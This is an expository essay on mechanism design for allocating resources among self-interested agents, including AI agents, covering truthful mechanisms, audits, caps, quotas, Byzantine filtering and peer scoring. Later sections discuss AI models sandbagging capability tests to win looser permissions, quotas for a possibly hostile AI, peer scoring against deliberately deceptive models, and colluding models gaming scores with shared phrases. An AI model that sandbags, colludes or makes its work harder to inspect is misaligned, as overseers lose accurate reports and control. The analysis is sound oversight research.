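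A planner that cuts down on computation can also make lying profitable. VCG makes honesty each agent's best strategy only if the planner finds the best plan for the reported values, and Nisan and Ronen warn that using an approximate calculation instead usually removes this incentive. Suppose C's project needs two units and is worth 19 if it gets them. To save time, the planner hands out one unit at a time to whichever agent reports the highest value for its next unit. If C honestly reports that one unit alone is worth nothing, A and B get the units and C gains nothing. If C claims 11 for each unit, it gets both, pays 18 and gains 1.

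C's lie improves the plan from 18 to 19, but because of the planner's shortcut, C had to guess what the others would report, which VCG was meant to make unnecessary. If B had valued its first unit at 9.5 instead of 8, C would have paid 19.5 for something worth 19.

The planner could look for an approximate method that does keep agents honest, but for some problems every such method is poor. Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer (2008) showed this for a planner that chooses a set of shared projects, such as links in a network. A method that only has to be fast, or only has to be truthful, can come much closer to the best choice than any method that is both. Their paper, *On the hardness of being truthful*, was the first to establish a large gap of this kind. Faster computers help with any given problem, but the number of possible plans can grow much faster than computing power.

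### When one agent's knowledge affects another's values

VCG assumes that each agent knows its own values. But suppose A and B both want a unit of computing capacity to analyse a dataset, and only A knows how good the data are. If the quality is q, the unit is worth p + q to A, where p is a benefit that only A knows. B depends more on the data, so the unit is worth 1 + 2q to B.

| | Private benefit p | Quality q | Value to A | Value to B | Who should get the unit |
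|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 | A |
| Case 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 13 | B |

The planner wants to treat these cases differently, but A's preferences are the same in both. At any price below 8, A wants the unit in both cases, and at any price above 8, A wants it in neither. At exactly 8, A does not mind who gets the unit and has no reason to lie, but the planner then has the same problem whenever A's value is 9.

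The difficulty arises because A knows both its estimate of the shared quality and its own private benefit. The economist Sushil Bikhchandani explains that no single number can represent both, since the other agents care only about the estimate, while A also cares about its private benefit.

*The Limits of Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) considers agents whose information has several parts and affects how the others value each plan. A planner may want a deterministic rule that keeps honesty best for an agent even when it knows everyone else's information, provided that the others are honest. The paper proves that, except in special cases, the only such rules choose the same plan whatever the agents report.

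This is a more serious limit than a factor of n, because the planner learns nothing it can use. It may well matter for AI agents that run research teams, since one team's findings often change the value of another's work. But the theorem does not cover rules that use lotteries, or planners that know enough about the agents' beliefs to rely on them. The planner also has more options when agents care only about their own share of the resources, as in the running example.

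### Planning without payments

A planner may have no currency that its agents value. In the running example, every agent wants as many units as possible, so an agent would always make a higher claim if that could win it more units. Under a deterministic truthful mechanism, the number of units an agent gets therefore cannot depend on its own report, and the planner learns nothing useful about the values.

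Voting has a similar weakness. Suppose nine agents choose a site for a shared warehouse, and the site with the most votes wins. Four agents prefer X to Y to Z, three prefer Y to X to Z, and two prefer Z to Y to X. If everyone votes honestly, X wins with four votes. But if the two supporters of Z vote for Y instead, Y wins with five votes, and they prefer Y to X.

Other voting rules would stop this lie but allow different ones, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in the 1970s. It covers any deterministic rule for choosing among three or more alternatives, if each alternative can win and the agents may rank them in any order. The only strategy-proof rules of this kind always choose the same agent's favourite.

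The planner can escape the theorem if it knows that some rankings will not occur, which is how the middle-report rule escapes it for the cold store. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) describes a rule that escapes it for computing clusters, where users need several resources in fixed proportions. A user's dominant resource is the one it takes the largest share of. The rule raises every user's share of its dominant resource at the same rate until a resource they need runs out.

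The example has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of the first user's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, so this user's dominant resource is memory, and each task takes 2/9 of it. Each of the second user's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so this user's dominant resource is processors, and each task takes 1/3 of them. The rule lets the first user run three tasks and the second run two. Each user then has two thirds of their dominant resource, and no processors are left.

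The first user cannot gain by misreporting what a task needs. The table assumes that users can run fractions of tasks.

| First user's report for each task | What it receives | Tasks it can really run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 processor, 4 GB (true) | 3 processors, 12 GB | 3 |
| 1 processor, 6 GB | 2.25 processors, 13.5 GB | 2.25 |
| 2 processors, 4 GB | 4.5 processors, 9 GB | 2.25 |
| 1 processor, 2 GB | 4.5 processors, 9 GB | 2.25 |

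Each lie gets the user more of one resource but less of the other, and it needs more of both to run more tasks.

The rule works without payments because it doesn't use information about what each task is worth. If each of the first user's tasks were worth 10 and each of the second user's were worth 1, the plan would be worth 32. A plan that gave the first user enough for 4.5 tasks and the second user nothing would be worth 45. Dominant resource fairness therefore suits a planner that wants to divide a cluster fairly, but not one that needs to prioritize the most valuable work.

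Users game shared clusters when the rules reward it. Ghodsi and colleagues gave two examples when they presented the rule. One company offered dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80 per cent of the time, and some users added loops that did nothing but keep the processors running. Another provider set separate quotas for the map and reduce stages of data-processing jobs, and users who found the map quota too low did their map work during the reduce stage. These users misled the system by how they ran their jobs, so a planner that relied on usage records instead of asking them would also have been misled.

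*Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance* (2014) objects that the economic models behind such rules ignore how jobs arrive and finish over time. A job given more resources finishes sooner and then frees them for other jobs, so a false report can change what is available later to every agent, including the liar. An agent might therefore benefit from lying over a whole day's work, even if a proof shows that it can't benefit in a single allocation.

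## Checking reports and limiting what they can change

A planner that trusts every report has to make honesty in the agents' interest, and for some goals this has serious drawbacks. It can often do better by measuring what it needs to know directly, checking some reports, or limiting how much any one report can change the plan.

### Measuring use instead of asking about needs

On Google's very large computing systems, the owner of each job stated how much memory it needed. The system could kill a task that went over this limit, so owners asked for more than they expected to use. Google charged them for whatever they reserved, but Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) report in *Autopilot* that charges and quotas had "only limited effect", because the harm to an owner from running out of memory usually far outweighed the savings from a smaller request.

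Google built Autopilot to set memory limits automatically, using records of how much memory each task uses. For a job that must not run out of memory, the simpler version sets the limit at the highest recent use plus a margin, typically 10 to 15 per cent. A more elaborate version tests many such rules on the job's history and picks the one that would have worked best. The table shows how much of their memory limit jobs left unused on average. A task with a soft limit may exceed it as long as the machine has memory to spare.

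| How the limit was set | Share of the limit unused |
|---|---|
| By the owner, hard limit | 60% |
| By the owner, soft limit | 46% |
| By Autopilot, simpler version | 31% |
| By Autopilot, more elaborate version | 23% |

Owners had to agree before their large, important jobs moved to Autopilot, so Rzadca and colleagues could not assign these jobs at random, and the groups in the table may differ in other ways. They therefore also followed 500 jobs that switched in the same month. The unused share fell from 75 to 20 per cent, and the wasted memory fell from the capacity of 1,870 machines to that of 162. Autopilot also cut the number of jobs that suffered badly from memory shortages to about a tenth, so it did not save memory by letting more tasks crash. By 2020, it managed jobs that accounted for 48 per cent of the resources Google used.

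A later system at Google, described in *Take it to the Limit* (Bashir, Deng and colleagues, 2021), predicted the peak use of whole machines and promised jobs more resources than a machine could supply if they all peaked at once. This raised usable processor capacity by 10 to 16 per cent. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of cloud computing research, reports that a system at Alibaba cut resource costs by more than 20 per cent.

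Clusters that still rely on requests waste a lot of capacity. According to the *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026), jobs at a computing centre for particle physics and astrophysics reserved 95 per cent of the memory and used 50 per cent. *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (2026) found that more than half the jobs on another research cluster used less than half of what they requested.

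Much of this waste has nothing to do with dishonesty. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) studied 7,399 jobs on a university cluster in 2024 and found that only about 20 per cent of the requested running times were within a factor of two of the real ones. Many users asked for far too much time, but 34 per cent of the jobs ran until they hit their limit, mostly, it seems probable, because the user had asked for too little. Users who lied to get more time would not ask for too little. Measurement helps with both lying and bad guessing, because the planner no longer has to rely on what users tell it.

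Sheinberg and colleagues conclude that schedulers should avoid relying on users' estimates, but this may go too far. *TARE* (2026) compared ways of predicting running times on several large computers. It found that users' requests were poor predictors for small jobs, but better than predictions from past jobs for the tenth of jobs that used the most resources. A planner that ignored reports would lose information about these larger jobs, where it matters most.

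Past usage may be an even worse guide to what AI agents need. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured AI coding agents on 144 software tasks. In the most extreme case, an agent's memory use peaked at 15.4 times its average, in bursts lasting a second or two. When an agent did the same task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and wrote a different solution each time. The paper's system therefore lets an agent declare before each step whether it will need much memory. The system treats the declaration as advice, enforces its own limits by slowing or freezing a process, and notifies the agent when a step has used too much. This feedback corrects an agent that asks for too little, but only the overall budget for its task restrains an agent that always declares a high need.

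An agent can also manipulate a measurement. The cluster users who ran empty loops to keep their machines made no false statements. Under Autopilot's simpler rule, a job that briefly fills its memory now and then will keep a high limit, because the rule is based on the highest recent use. An agent that would have lied about its needs can waste resources instead, so measurement deters it only if the waste leaves the agent worse off. Measuring use also doesn't reveal how much that use is worth. If C keeps its unit of computing capacity busy all day, the planner still does not know whether the results are worth 5 or 20.

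### Audits and penalties

A planner that has to ask can check some of the answers. Suppose the planner in the running example can find out what a unit is really worth to C, but checking is expensive, so it checks only a fraction q of claims. If it catches C lying, it withholds the unit and imposes a penalty P. C gains 5 from a lie that succeeds, so lying does not pay if

(1 − q) × 5 ≤ q × P, or P ≥ 5(1 − q)/q.

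| Share of claims checked | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 10% | 45 |
| 1% | 495 |

With a large enough penalty, the planner could make audits as rare as it liked, but an AI agent may have little to lose beyond the resource it asked for. Large penalties are also dangerous when audits are sometimes wrong, because an honest agent could lose 495 over a faulty audit.

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, worked out how many audits a planner needs when penalties have an upper limit and honest agents must never lose by being honest. Each agent reports a score t between 0 and 1 and wants the highest possible grade. The planner chooses a minimum grade γ, which it gives without checking to anyone who reports γ or less. It checks a higher report with probability

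q = (t − γ)/(t + ξ),

where ξ is the largest penalty it can impose. An agent that falsely reports t then expects (1 − q)t − qξ, which is exactly γ whatever the value of t. Since every honest agent gets at least γ, nobody gains by lying.

If the planner wants every grade to be exactly right, it must set γ to 0. If it can also punish agents only by withholding the grade, the penalty ξ is 0 and it must check every report above 0. With a penalty of 1, it needs to check a report of 1 only half the time. Keeping the penalty at 0 and raising γ to 0.5 also halves the checks on reports of 1, but it gives every agent that deserves less than 0.5 too high a grade. Meir and colleagues proved that no other mechanism with the same safeguards offers a better tradeoff between audits and undeserved grades.

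They applied the rule to US incomes in 2013, limiting the penalty for cheating to a person's whole income. The government could collect the correct tax by auditing 30 per cent of taxpayers. If it capped the top tax rate at 25 per cent, it would need to audit only 14.6 per cent, but would undertax people by 0.3 percentage points on average. These figures assume that an audit always finds the truth. If a capable agent might do badly in a test by chance, the planner can't punish every mismatch without punishing honest agents. Meir and colleagues suggest mechanisms for that case, but these may not be the best possible.

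The planner can also choose whom to check. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, trace research on costly checks to a 1979 paper by the economist Robert Townsend, which had one agent and allowed payments. They study several agents competing for one item, with no payments at all. Suppose the planner has one machine to give to either of two sites. Each site wants it, and only the site knows how much the planner would gain by placing it there, which could be anything from 0 to 10 with equal likelihood. A check costs 0.8 and reveals the true figure. The best mechanism singles out one site, say the first, as the favoured agent:

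1. If the second site reports less than 4, the first site gets the machine, and the planner checks nobody.
2. If the second site reports more than 4, the planner checks whichever site made the higher report, and gives it the machine if the report is true.

The second site can never get the machine by lying, because the planner always checks it before giving it the machine. In one case the first site gets the machine whatever it reports, and in the other it gets it only if it passes a check. Honesty is therefore best for both sites, and the planner needs no penalty beyond withholding the machine.

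The threshold is 4 because at that value the planner is indifferent about whether to check. The first site is worth 5 on average. If the second is worth 4, the better of the two is worth 5.8 on average, which leaves 5 after the planner pays for a check.

| Method | Average gain to the planner |
|---|---|
| Pick a site without checking | 5.00 |
| Always check the higher report | 5.87 |
| Use a favoured agent | 6.08 |
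| Know both values for free | 6.67 |

Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that if the agents' values are independent and checks are always accurate, no mechanism without payments does better, however many rounds of messages and checks it uses. The planner must also keep to its announced rule, even though checks on honest sites never uncover a lie and it will be tempted to skip them to save the 0.8.

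A less obvious weakness is that an AI agent could benefit from making its work harder to inspect. Other things being equal, the planner should favour the agent that is most expensive to check, and no agent is ever worse off for being the favourite. The model leaves this out because it takes the cost of checking as fixed, but a planner that used the mechanism for long would have to consider it.

In other cases the planner learns the truth only after it has allocated the resource. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study a single prize whose winner faces a limited penalty for a false claim. With many competitors, the best mechanism shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then picks a winner from the list at random. The planner does not try to pick the single best agent, because agents would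 risk a small penalty if the highest claim were sure to win. It gives weak agents some chance of winning so that they have something to lose by exaggerating.

### Paying after the work is done

Some reports concern work that the planner will later see. The limits on truthful scheduling assumed that it could not observe how long each task took. If it can, and if it pays only afterwards, Nisan and Ronen showed that it can have both honest machines and the best schedule:

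1. The planner asks each machine how long every task would take it, and computes the best schedule from the answers.
2. The machines do the work, and the planner records the times.
3. It pays each machine for the time it worked, plus a bonus that falls by 1 for every hour before all the work is finished. It calculates this finishing time from the machine's own recorded times and the other machines' reports.

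In Nisan and Ronen's example, machine 1 needs 10, 30 and 45 hours for three tasks, and machine 2 needs 100, 60 and 100. The best schedule gives tasks 1 and 3 to machine 1 and task 2 to machine 2, and finishes in 60 hours.

| What machine 1 does | Tasks it receives | Its bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly and works at full speed | 1 and 3 | −60 |
| Claims that task 3 would take 200 hours | 1 and 2 | −100 |
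| Claims that task 2 would take 4 hours | 1, 2 and 3 | −85 |
| Reports honestly but takes 100 hours instead of 55 | 1 and 3 | −100 |

The payment for time exactly covers the machine's costs, so the machine gains only through the bonus, which is highest when the work finishes as early as possible. The schedule that is best for the planner is therefore also best for the machine. To avoid negative bonuses, the planner can add to each machine's bonus the time the other machine would have needed to do everything alone. Machine 1's bonus is then 260 − 60 = 200, and machine 2's is 85 − 60 = 25. The planner can also scale the bonuses down as much as it likes without making lies profitable, so in theory it can pay almost nothing extra for honesty.

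In practice, anything else the machine wanted would easily outweigh a very small bonus. Machine 1 could take 60 hours instead of 55 without lowering its bonus, and the planner would pay it for five hours that it might spend on a project of its own. The planner also has to find the best schedule, which can take an impractical amount of computing. As with VCG, the payments no longer guarantee honesty if the planner settles for an approximate answer. Nisan and Ronen found a fast method that comes as close to the best schedule as the planner likes, but only for a fixed number of machines whose running times stay within known bounds.

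### Claims that agents can withhold but not fake

A machine can run below its top speed but not above it. Evidence is often one-sided in this way. A depot with 50 parts can hide 20 from an inspector, but a depot with 30 cannot show 50. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied such cases in a 1986 model where an agent's type limits which claims it can make. Bergemann and colleagues use the same idea to model sandbagging.

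One-sided evidence, which agents can hide but not fake, protects only some plans. Suppose depots like getting repair work, and the planner gives the most work to depots that show the most parts. A depot then has no reason to hide parts and no way to exaggerate, so the planner learns the truth without audits or payments. But suppose the planner wants to bring every depot up to 60 parts. A depot with 50 should receive 10. If it hides 20, it receives 30 and ends up with 80. To remove the temptation, the planner would have to send a depot that shows 50 parts at least as many as one that shows 30, so it could no longer send more parts to the depots that have fewer.

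An agent therefore has a reason to hide what it has only when the planner wants to treat it worse for showing more. When agents report their stocks, this suggests that a planner should be more suspicious of those that claim to have little than of those that promise a lot, as long as it can make the second group deliver what they promise.

### Caps

A planner with no evidence can still limit what an agent gets by asking. In a model by Bergemann and colleagues, an agent knows the true need, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but wants a fixed amount more, say 0.3. The planner wants to match the true need, and its loss is the square of its error, so an error of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.09.

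| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Grant whatever the agent requests | 0.09 |
| Ignore the agent and always allot 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Grant requests up to a cap of 0.7 | 0.054 |

With the cap, the agent still gets 0.3 too much whenever the true need is below 0.4. When the true need is higher, the agent gets 0.7, which is at most 0.3 away from the true need and usually much closer. In this example, the cap therefore never increases the error and often reduces it, and the planner does not have to detect any lies. Subtracting 0.3 from each request would fail, as deducting the depots' padding did.

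The best cap is 1 minus the extra amount the agent wants (its bias). As the bias grows, the planner can make less use of what the agent knows. With a bias of 0.5, the best cap is 0.5 and every request reaches it, so the planner gains nothing by asking. A planner that does not know the bias has to choose a cap between the best caps for the possible biases. If half the agents want 0.1 more and half want 0.3 more, the best single cap is about 0.78.

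A planner that is unsure of an agent's bias might try to learn about it from tests of ability. AI companies already make a model's permissions depend on how it performs in such tests, and some models have deliberately underperformed, or sandbagged, in them. Bergemann and colleagues ask how caps should depend on test results if agents can sandbag. They assume that the planner knows how bias varies with ability, but not how able a given agent is.

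Suppose half the agents are strong and can use any amount up to 1, while the other half are weak and can use at most 0.8. If strong agents have a bias of 0.1 and weak agents 0.4, the ideal caps are 0.9 for the strong and 0.6 for the weak. A strong agent has no reason to fail the test, because failing would lower its cap, and a weak agent would like the higher cap but can't pass. The planner therefore does as well as if it knew each agent's type.

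With the biases reversed, the ideal cap for strong agents is 0.6. Weak agents, whose bias is only 0.1, can't use more than 0.8 and need no tighter cap. If the planner announces these caps, strong agents will fail the test on purpose to get the looser one. The planner's best option is a single cap of about 0.71 for everyone, which raises the average loss from 0.042 to 0.047. The test is then useless, because the planner could have set the same cap without it.

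Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities. If more able agents are never more biased than less able ones, testing works as well as knowing every agent's type. If more able agents are never less biased, testing doesn't help, and a single set of permissions is best. In mixed cases, the planner can relax the cap for agents that pass the hardest tests if those agents are known to be well aligned. It also has to treat some agents in the middle of the ability range alike.

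The outcome for an AI planner or its designers depends on which case they are in, and nobody has settled which case applies to advanced AI systems. The answer may also vary by task. A better test would help in either case. Bergemann and colleagues mention attempts to reveal hidden abilities by adding a little random noise to a model's internal workings, which might make some forms of sandbagging impossible.

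### Quotas and restricted information

A cap limits how much one agent can get, while a quota limits how many cases an agent may select but lets it choose which ones. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) analyses quotas for an AI that might be entirely on the planner's side or entirely against it. Its main example is medical treatment. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The planner knows what share of a group would benefit, but only the AI can tell which patients would.

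Suppose 60 out of 100 patients would benefit from treatment, and treating a patient is worth 1 if they benefit and −1 if they don't. If the planner ignores the AI, it should treat everyone, which is worth 60 − 40 = 20, or 0.2 per patient. If it relies on the AI, it should require the AI to pick exactly 60 patients. An aligned AI picks the 60 who benefit, which is worth 0.6 per patient. A hostile AI picks the 40 who don't benefit and has to fill the quota with 20 who do, which is worth −0.2 per patient. Without the quota, it would pick only the 40, which is worth −0.4 per patient.

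The planner can thus gain or lose 0.4 by relying on the AI. Fudenberg and Liang show that the possible gain and loss are always equal if the AI has unrestricted information, because whatever helps a friendly AI choose well also helps a hostile one choose badly. In that case, a planner should rely on the AI only if the planner gives the best case more weight than the worst.

The planner can improve these odds by withholding some information from the AI. Suppose 8 out of 18 patients would benefit from treatment, and the planner gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8. With full information and a quota of 8, the AI could produce 8 or −8, for a weighted result of −2, so the planner would do better to treat nobody. Now suppose the planner lowers the quota to 3 and gives the AI only data that cannot single out patients with less than a one-third chance of benefiting. A friendly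 AI can still pick 3 patients who benefit, while a hostile one has to pick at least 1 who does along with 2 who do not, for a result of −1. The weighted result is then 0.5, which is better than treating nobody.

This works because the restriction lets the data be conclusive about who will benefit, but not about who won't. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this is the right kind of restriction when fewer than half of a group would benefit, and that the opposite kind is right when more than half would. They also show that a planner should rely on the AI first for groups where close to half would benefit. The planner's own guess is worth least in those groups, so the planner gives up the least by letting the AI choose.

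The quota is easy to enforce, since the planner only has to count, but the restriction on information is much harder. The planner must know a good deal about a set of data to be sure it cannot be used to single out the patients who won't benefit, and an AI may find patterns in it that nobody else has noticed. The planner can also choose which files an outside adviser sees, but it cannot withhold the many facts that local agents discover for themselves, such as what is in a depot's storeroom. The quota is therefore the more useful half of the proposal for local agents.

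### Agents that may report anything

The methods so far assume that the planner knows roughly what agents want, or at least what the worst of them could do to a single decision. Engineers who design distributed systems often assume less. They call an agent Byzantine if it may send any message, whether because it is broken, hacked, or hostile.

*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for agents such as power stations, which together have to meet a changing demand at the lowest cost. There is no central planner. Each station keeps its own estimate of the price of power, adjusts its output to that price, and repeatedly averages its estimate with those of its neighbours. If all the stations follow the procedure, the average error per round shrinks towards zero. But a single Byzantine station can move the average to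 any value. If a station's own estimate is 7 and its neighbours send 6, 7, 8 and 1,000, the plain average is about 206.

One remedy is the trimmed mean. If at most one neighbour is Byzantine, the station discards the highest and lowest messages and averages the others with its own estimate, which gives (7 + 8 + 7)/3, or about 7.3. Another is clipping, which limits how much any one message can change the result. Neither requires knowing who is lying or why, so both avoid Doug's regress of motives.

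Because Byzantine agents may ignore any plan, nobody can guarantee the best plan for the whole group. Wang and colleagues therefore aim for the best plan for the honest agents alone. Even then, the total error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which they regard as inevitable, so better filters reduce the average error but cannot remove it. In the example, the honest estimates average 7 and the trimmed mean is 7.3. A Byzantine station that sent 8.5 every time would cause the same error as one that sent 1,000, and would be harder to notice.

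To use these filters, a planner also needs some reason to expect the reports to be similar. All the stations are estimating the same price, so an estimate far from the rest is probably wrong. But agents' needs and values differ for good reasons. If the planner in the running example discarded the highest and lowest values for a first unit, it would throw out A's honest 10 along with C's 5, even though A should get a unit before anyone else.

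## Comparing agents' reports, and collusion

A planner can also compare reports that are related but not expected to be similar. If one depot reports that snow has closed the coast road, other depots on that road should report late deliveries. A planner can use these connections to reward honesty even if it never learns whether any particular report was true.

### Bets on what others will report

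Suppose two agents each test a sample from a batch of parts, and the batch is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, both get a high reading, H. If it is bad, one agent gets a low reading, L, and the other gets H, and each agent is equally likely to be the one with L. The planner wants to use only good batches. Both agents want the planner to use every batch, so an agent with a low reading has a reason to report H. Bergemann and colleagues analyse an example with this structure.

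Each agent can infer something about the other's reading from its own. An agent with L knows that the other has H. Out of four typical batches, two give both agents H, one gives only the first agent L, and one gives only the second agent L. Each agent gets H in three of the four batches, and in two of those three the other agent also gets H, so an agent with H thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other has it too.

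Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, showed how a seller can use such knowledge. In the auctions they studied, bidders know something about one another that the seller does not. They worked out when a well-chosen auction earns the seller as much, on average, as if it knew what every bidder was willing to pay. The result depends on lotteries, which work like bets on what the other bidders will report. The planner in the example could attach a bet to each report:

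| Report | If the other reports H | If the other reports L | Average for an honest agent | Average for a liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | −10 | +20 | 0 | −10 |
| L | 0 | −30 | 0 | −10 |

If the other agent is honest, an honest agent breaks even on average and a liar loses 10. An agent that gains less than 10 from using a bad batch should therefore tell the truth. But the bets are risky even for honest agents, since one that truthfully reports H loses 10 two times out of three. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof that Crémer and McLean's result fails if bidders dislike risk or can lose only a limited amount.

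Peer scoring uses the same idea, rewarding an agent for how well its report predicts the other agents' reports. Bergemann and colleagues use the score 2p − s, where p is the probability that an agent of the reported type would assign to the other agent's actual report, and s is the sum of the squares of that type's probabilities. Type H assigns probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so s is 5/9. Type L assigns 1 and 0, so s is 1.

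| Report | Score if the other reports H | Score if the other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent with H expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from telling the truth and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 from lying. An agent with L knows that the other will report H, so it expects 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases, and the planner can scale up the scores if an agent could gain more than that by lying.

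### Types that expect the same reports

Peer scoring works only if agents of different types hold different beliefs about the others. If two types hold the same beliefs, they expect the same score from any given report, and scaling up the scores does not help. In the running example, suppose the three teams work on unrelated projects. C then expects the same reports from A and B whether a unit is worth 5 or 20 to it, so a peer score cannot discourage C from claiming 20 when a unit is worth 5.

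Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, criticize Crémer and McLean's result on the grounds that what a bidder believes about the others may not reveal what it wants for itself. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for research in economic theory, reports a failure of this kind. One of its methods was meant to reward honest grading, but it scored each grader against a figure independent of what that grader had seen. A grader could therefore do at least as well by always giving the same grade, and the system's reviewer rejected the scheme.

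Types with nearly the same beliefs are a milder problem. Suppose an agent that exaggerates its needs by d gains d but lowers its expected score by 100d². Exaggerating by 1 would lower its score by 100, but exaggerating by 0.005 gains it 0.005 and lowers its score by only 0.0025. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) shows that no multiple of a score like this can remove the incentive to tell very small lies, and concludes that a planner may still need some verification. But larger multiples make the lies smaller. Here, multiplying the score by ten cuts the most profitable lie from 0.005 to 0.0005, which would rarely matter to a planner.

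### Peer scoring of language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) get the probabilities for peer scoring from a language model, so the planner need not know the agents' beliefs in advance. Several models answer the same question, and nobody has to know the correct answer. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another model's answer. The model whose answer the expert reads scores the logarithm of the second estimate divided by the first. If reading A's answer raises the expert's probability for B's answer from 10 to 40 per cent, A scores log 4, or about 1.4. If it lowers the probability from 10 to 5 per cent, A scores about −0.7.

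Qiu and colleagues used about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, rewarding the answer with the higher peer score in each pair. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert was only about a sixtieth of the model's size. Training worked less well when it rewarded answers that a 7-billion-parameter model judged good.

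A weak expert can be an advantage. Models that judged answers directly did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer scores still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert cannot work out the answer itself, so it depends more on the one it reads. A misleading answer then makes the expert's estimate worse and gets a lower score. This is evidence against the modelling objection's premise that a planner must be much more powerful than its agents.

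The scores are less reliable for single reports. The honest version of a model outscored its deceptive version on between 44 and 81 per cent of questions, depending on the models involved. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A question about local stocks is probably more like general knowledge than mathematics. It is also harder to check against other agents' answers, because an agent may be the only one that knows what is in its storeroom.

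### Rewards that depend on disagreement

Bergemann and colleagues also use comparisons to influence what agents do. Suppose two agents each choose how many spare parts to stock at their own depot. Both know the right number is 40, but the planner does not. One wants to stock 3 more than that and the other 3 fewer, and each agent's loss is the square of the difference between the number it stocks and the number it wants. If the planner doesn't intervene, they choose 43 and 37.

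The planner now charges each agent 4.5 times the square of the difference between their two numbers. The agents settle on 40.3 and 39.7, and a larger charge would bring them closer to 40. The planner does not need to know the right number or the size of the biases. These coupled rewards also produce only one equilibrium (a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own), so the agents cannot settle on a worse one.

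The method relies on a strong assumption about the biases. In this example they are equal and opposite, so the agents meet at the right number. If the second agent wanted only 1 too few, the agents would choose 41.2 and 40.8. If both wanted 3 too many, they would both choose 43 and pay nothing. Bergemann and colleagues can adjust the rewards for unequal biases, but only if the biases lie on a known curve. For example, the planner might know that the second agent's bias is always a third of the first's, in the opposite direction. Bergemann and colleagues accept that real biases may not follow any such curve, and leave open how to design the rewards if they don't. Copies of one model seem especially unlikely to have opposite biases.

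### Shared lies

Under peer scoring, honesty is the best choice for an agent that expects the others to be honest, but lying may be better if it expects them to lie. Suppose one of the agents testing batches reports L and the other reports H, whatever their readings. The first scores 1 and would get only 7/9 by switching to H. The second scores 1/9 and would get −1 by switching to L. Neither has a reason to change, and the planner learns nothing about the batches.

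Agents can also score higher by colluding than by being honest. If both always report H, each scores 7/9 every time, compared with an average of 2/3 if both are honest, and the planner uses every bad batch. The agents need some trust in each other, because either could raise its own score to 1 by reporting L. A planner that knows half the batches are bad will suspect something when it never sees an L, but it will not know which batches to reject.

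Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a version of peer scoring in 2005, and *Theorist Toolbox* notes that it has the same weakness. Honesty is one of many equilibria, and agents can score at least as well in others where their reports contain no information. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under their scoring rule, no equilibrium gives agents a higher score than the honest one if everyone has the same beliefs about how the answers are related. But colluding agents could behave in ways the theorem doesn't cover. For example, they could add the same unusual phrase to all their answers, which might make each answer a good predictor of the others.

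Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four models in which one, two or three were told to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored better than the honest ones. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The deceptive models answered separately, so models that agreed on one false answer might have scored higher. Qiu and colleagues call collusion a challenging problem for further research. Bergemann and colleagues also leave to future work the design of mechanisms in which every equilibrium gives the planner what it wants.

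The VCG mechanism, which charges each agent for the losses its report causes the others, makes honesty an agent's best choice even when the others lie. But it protects the planner only against agents that lie separately. Suppose the planner has two units of computing capacity to allocate. Agent A needs both and values the pair at 18, while agents B and C each want one unit and value it at 5.

| Claims by B and C | Who gets the units | True value of the plan | B's gain after paying | C's gain after paying |
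|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 (true) | A gets both | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 and 5 | One each to B and C | 10 | 5 − 13 = −8 | 5 |
| 18 and 18 | One each to B and C | 10 | 5 | 5 |

If B lies alone, it pays 13 for a unit worth 5. If B and C both lie, neither pays anything. The others' reported total would be 18 without B, and it is still 18 with B present because C reports 18, so B appears to take nothing from them and is charged nothing. C is charged nothing for the same reason. The planner collects no money, and the plan is worth 10 instead of 18.

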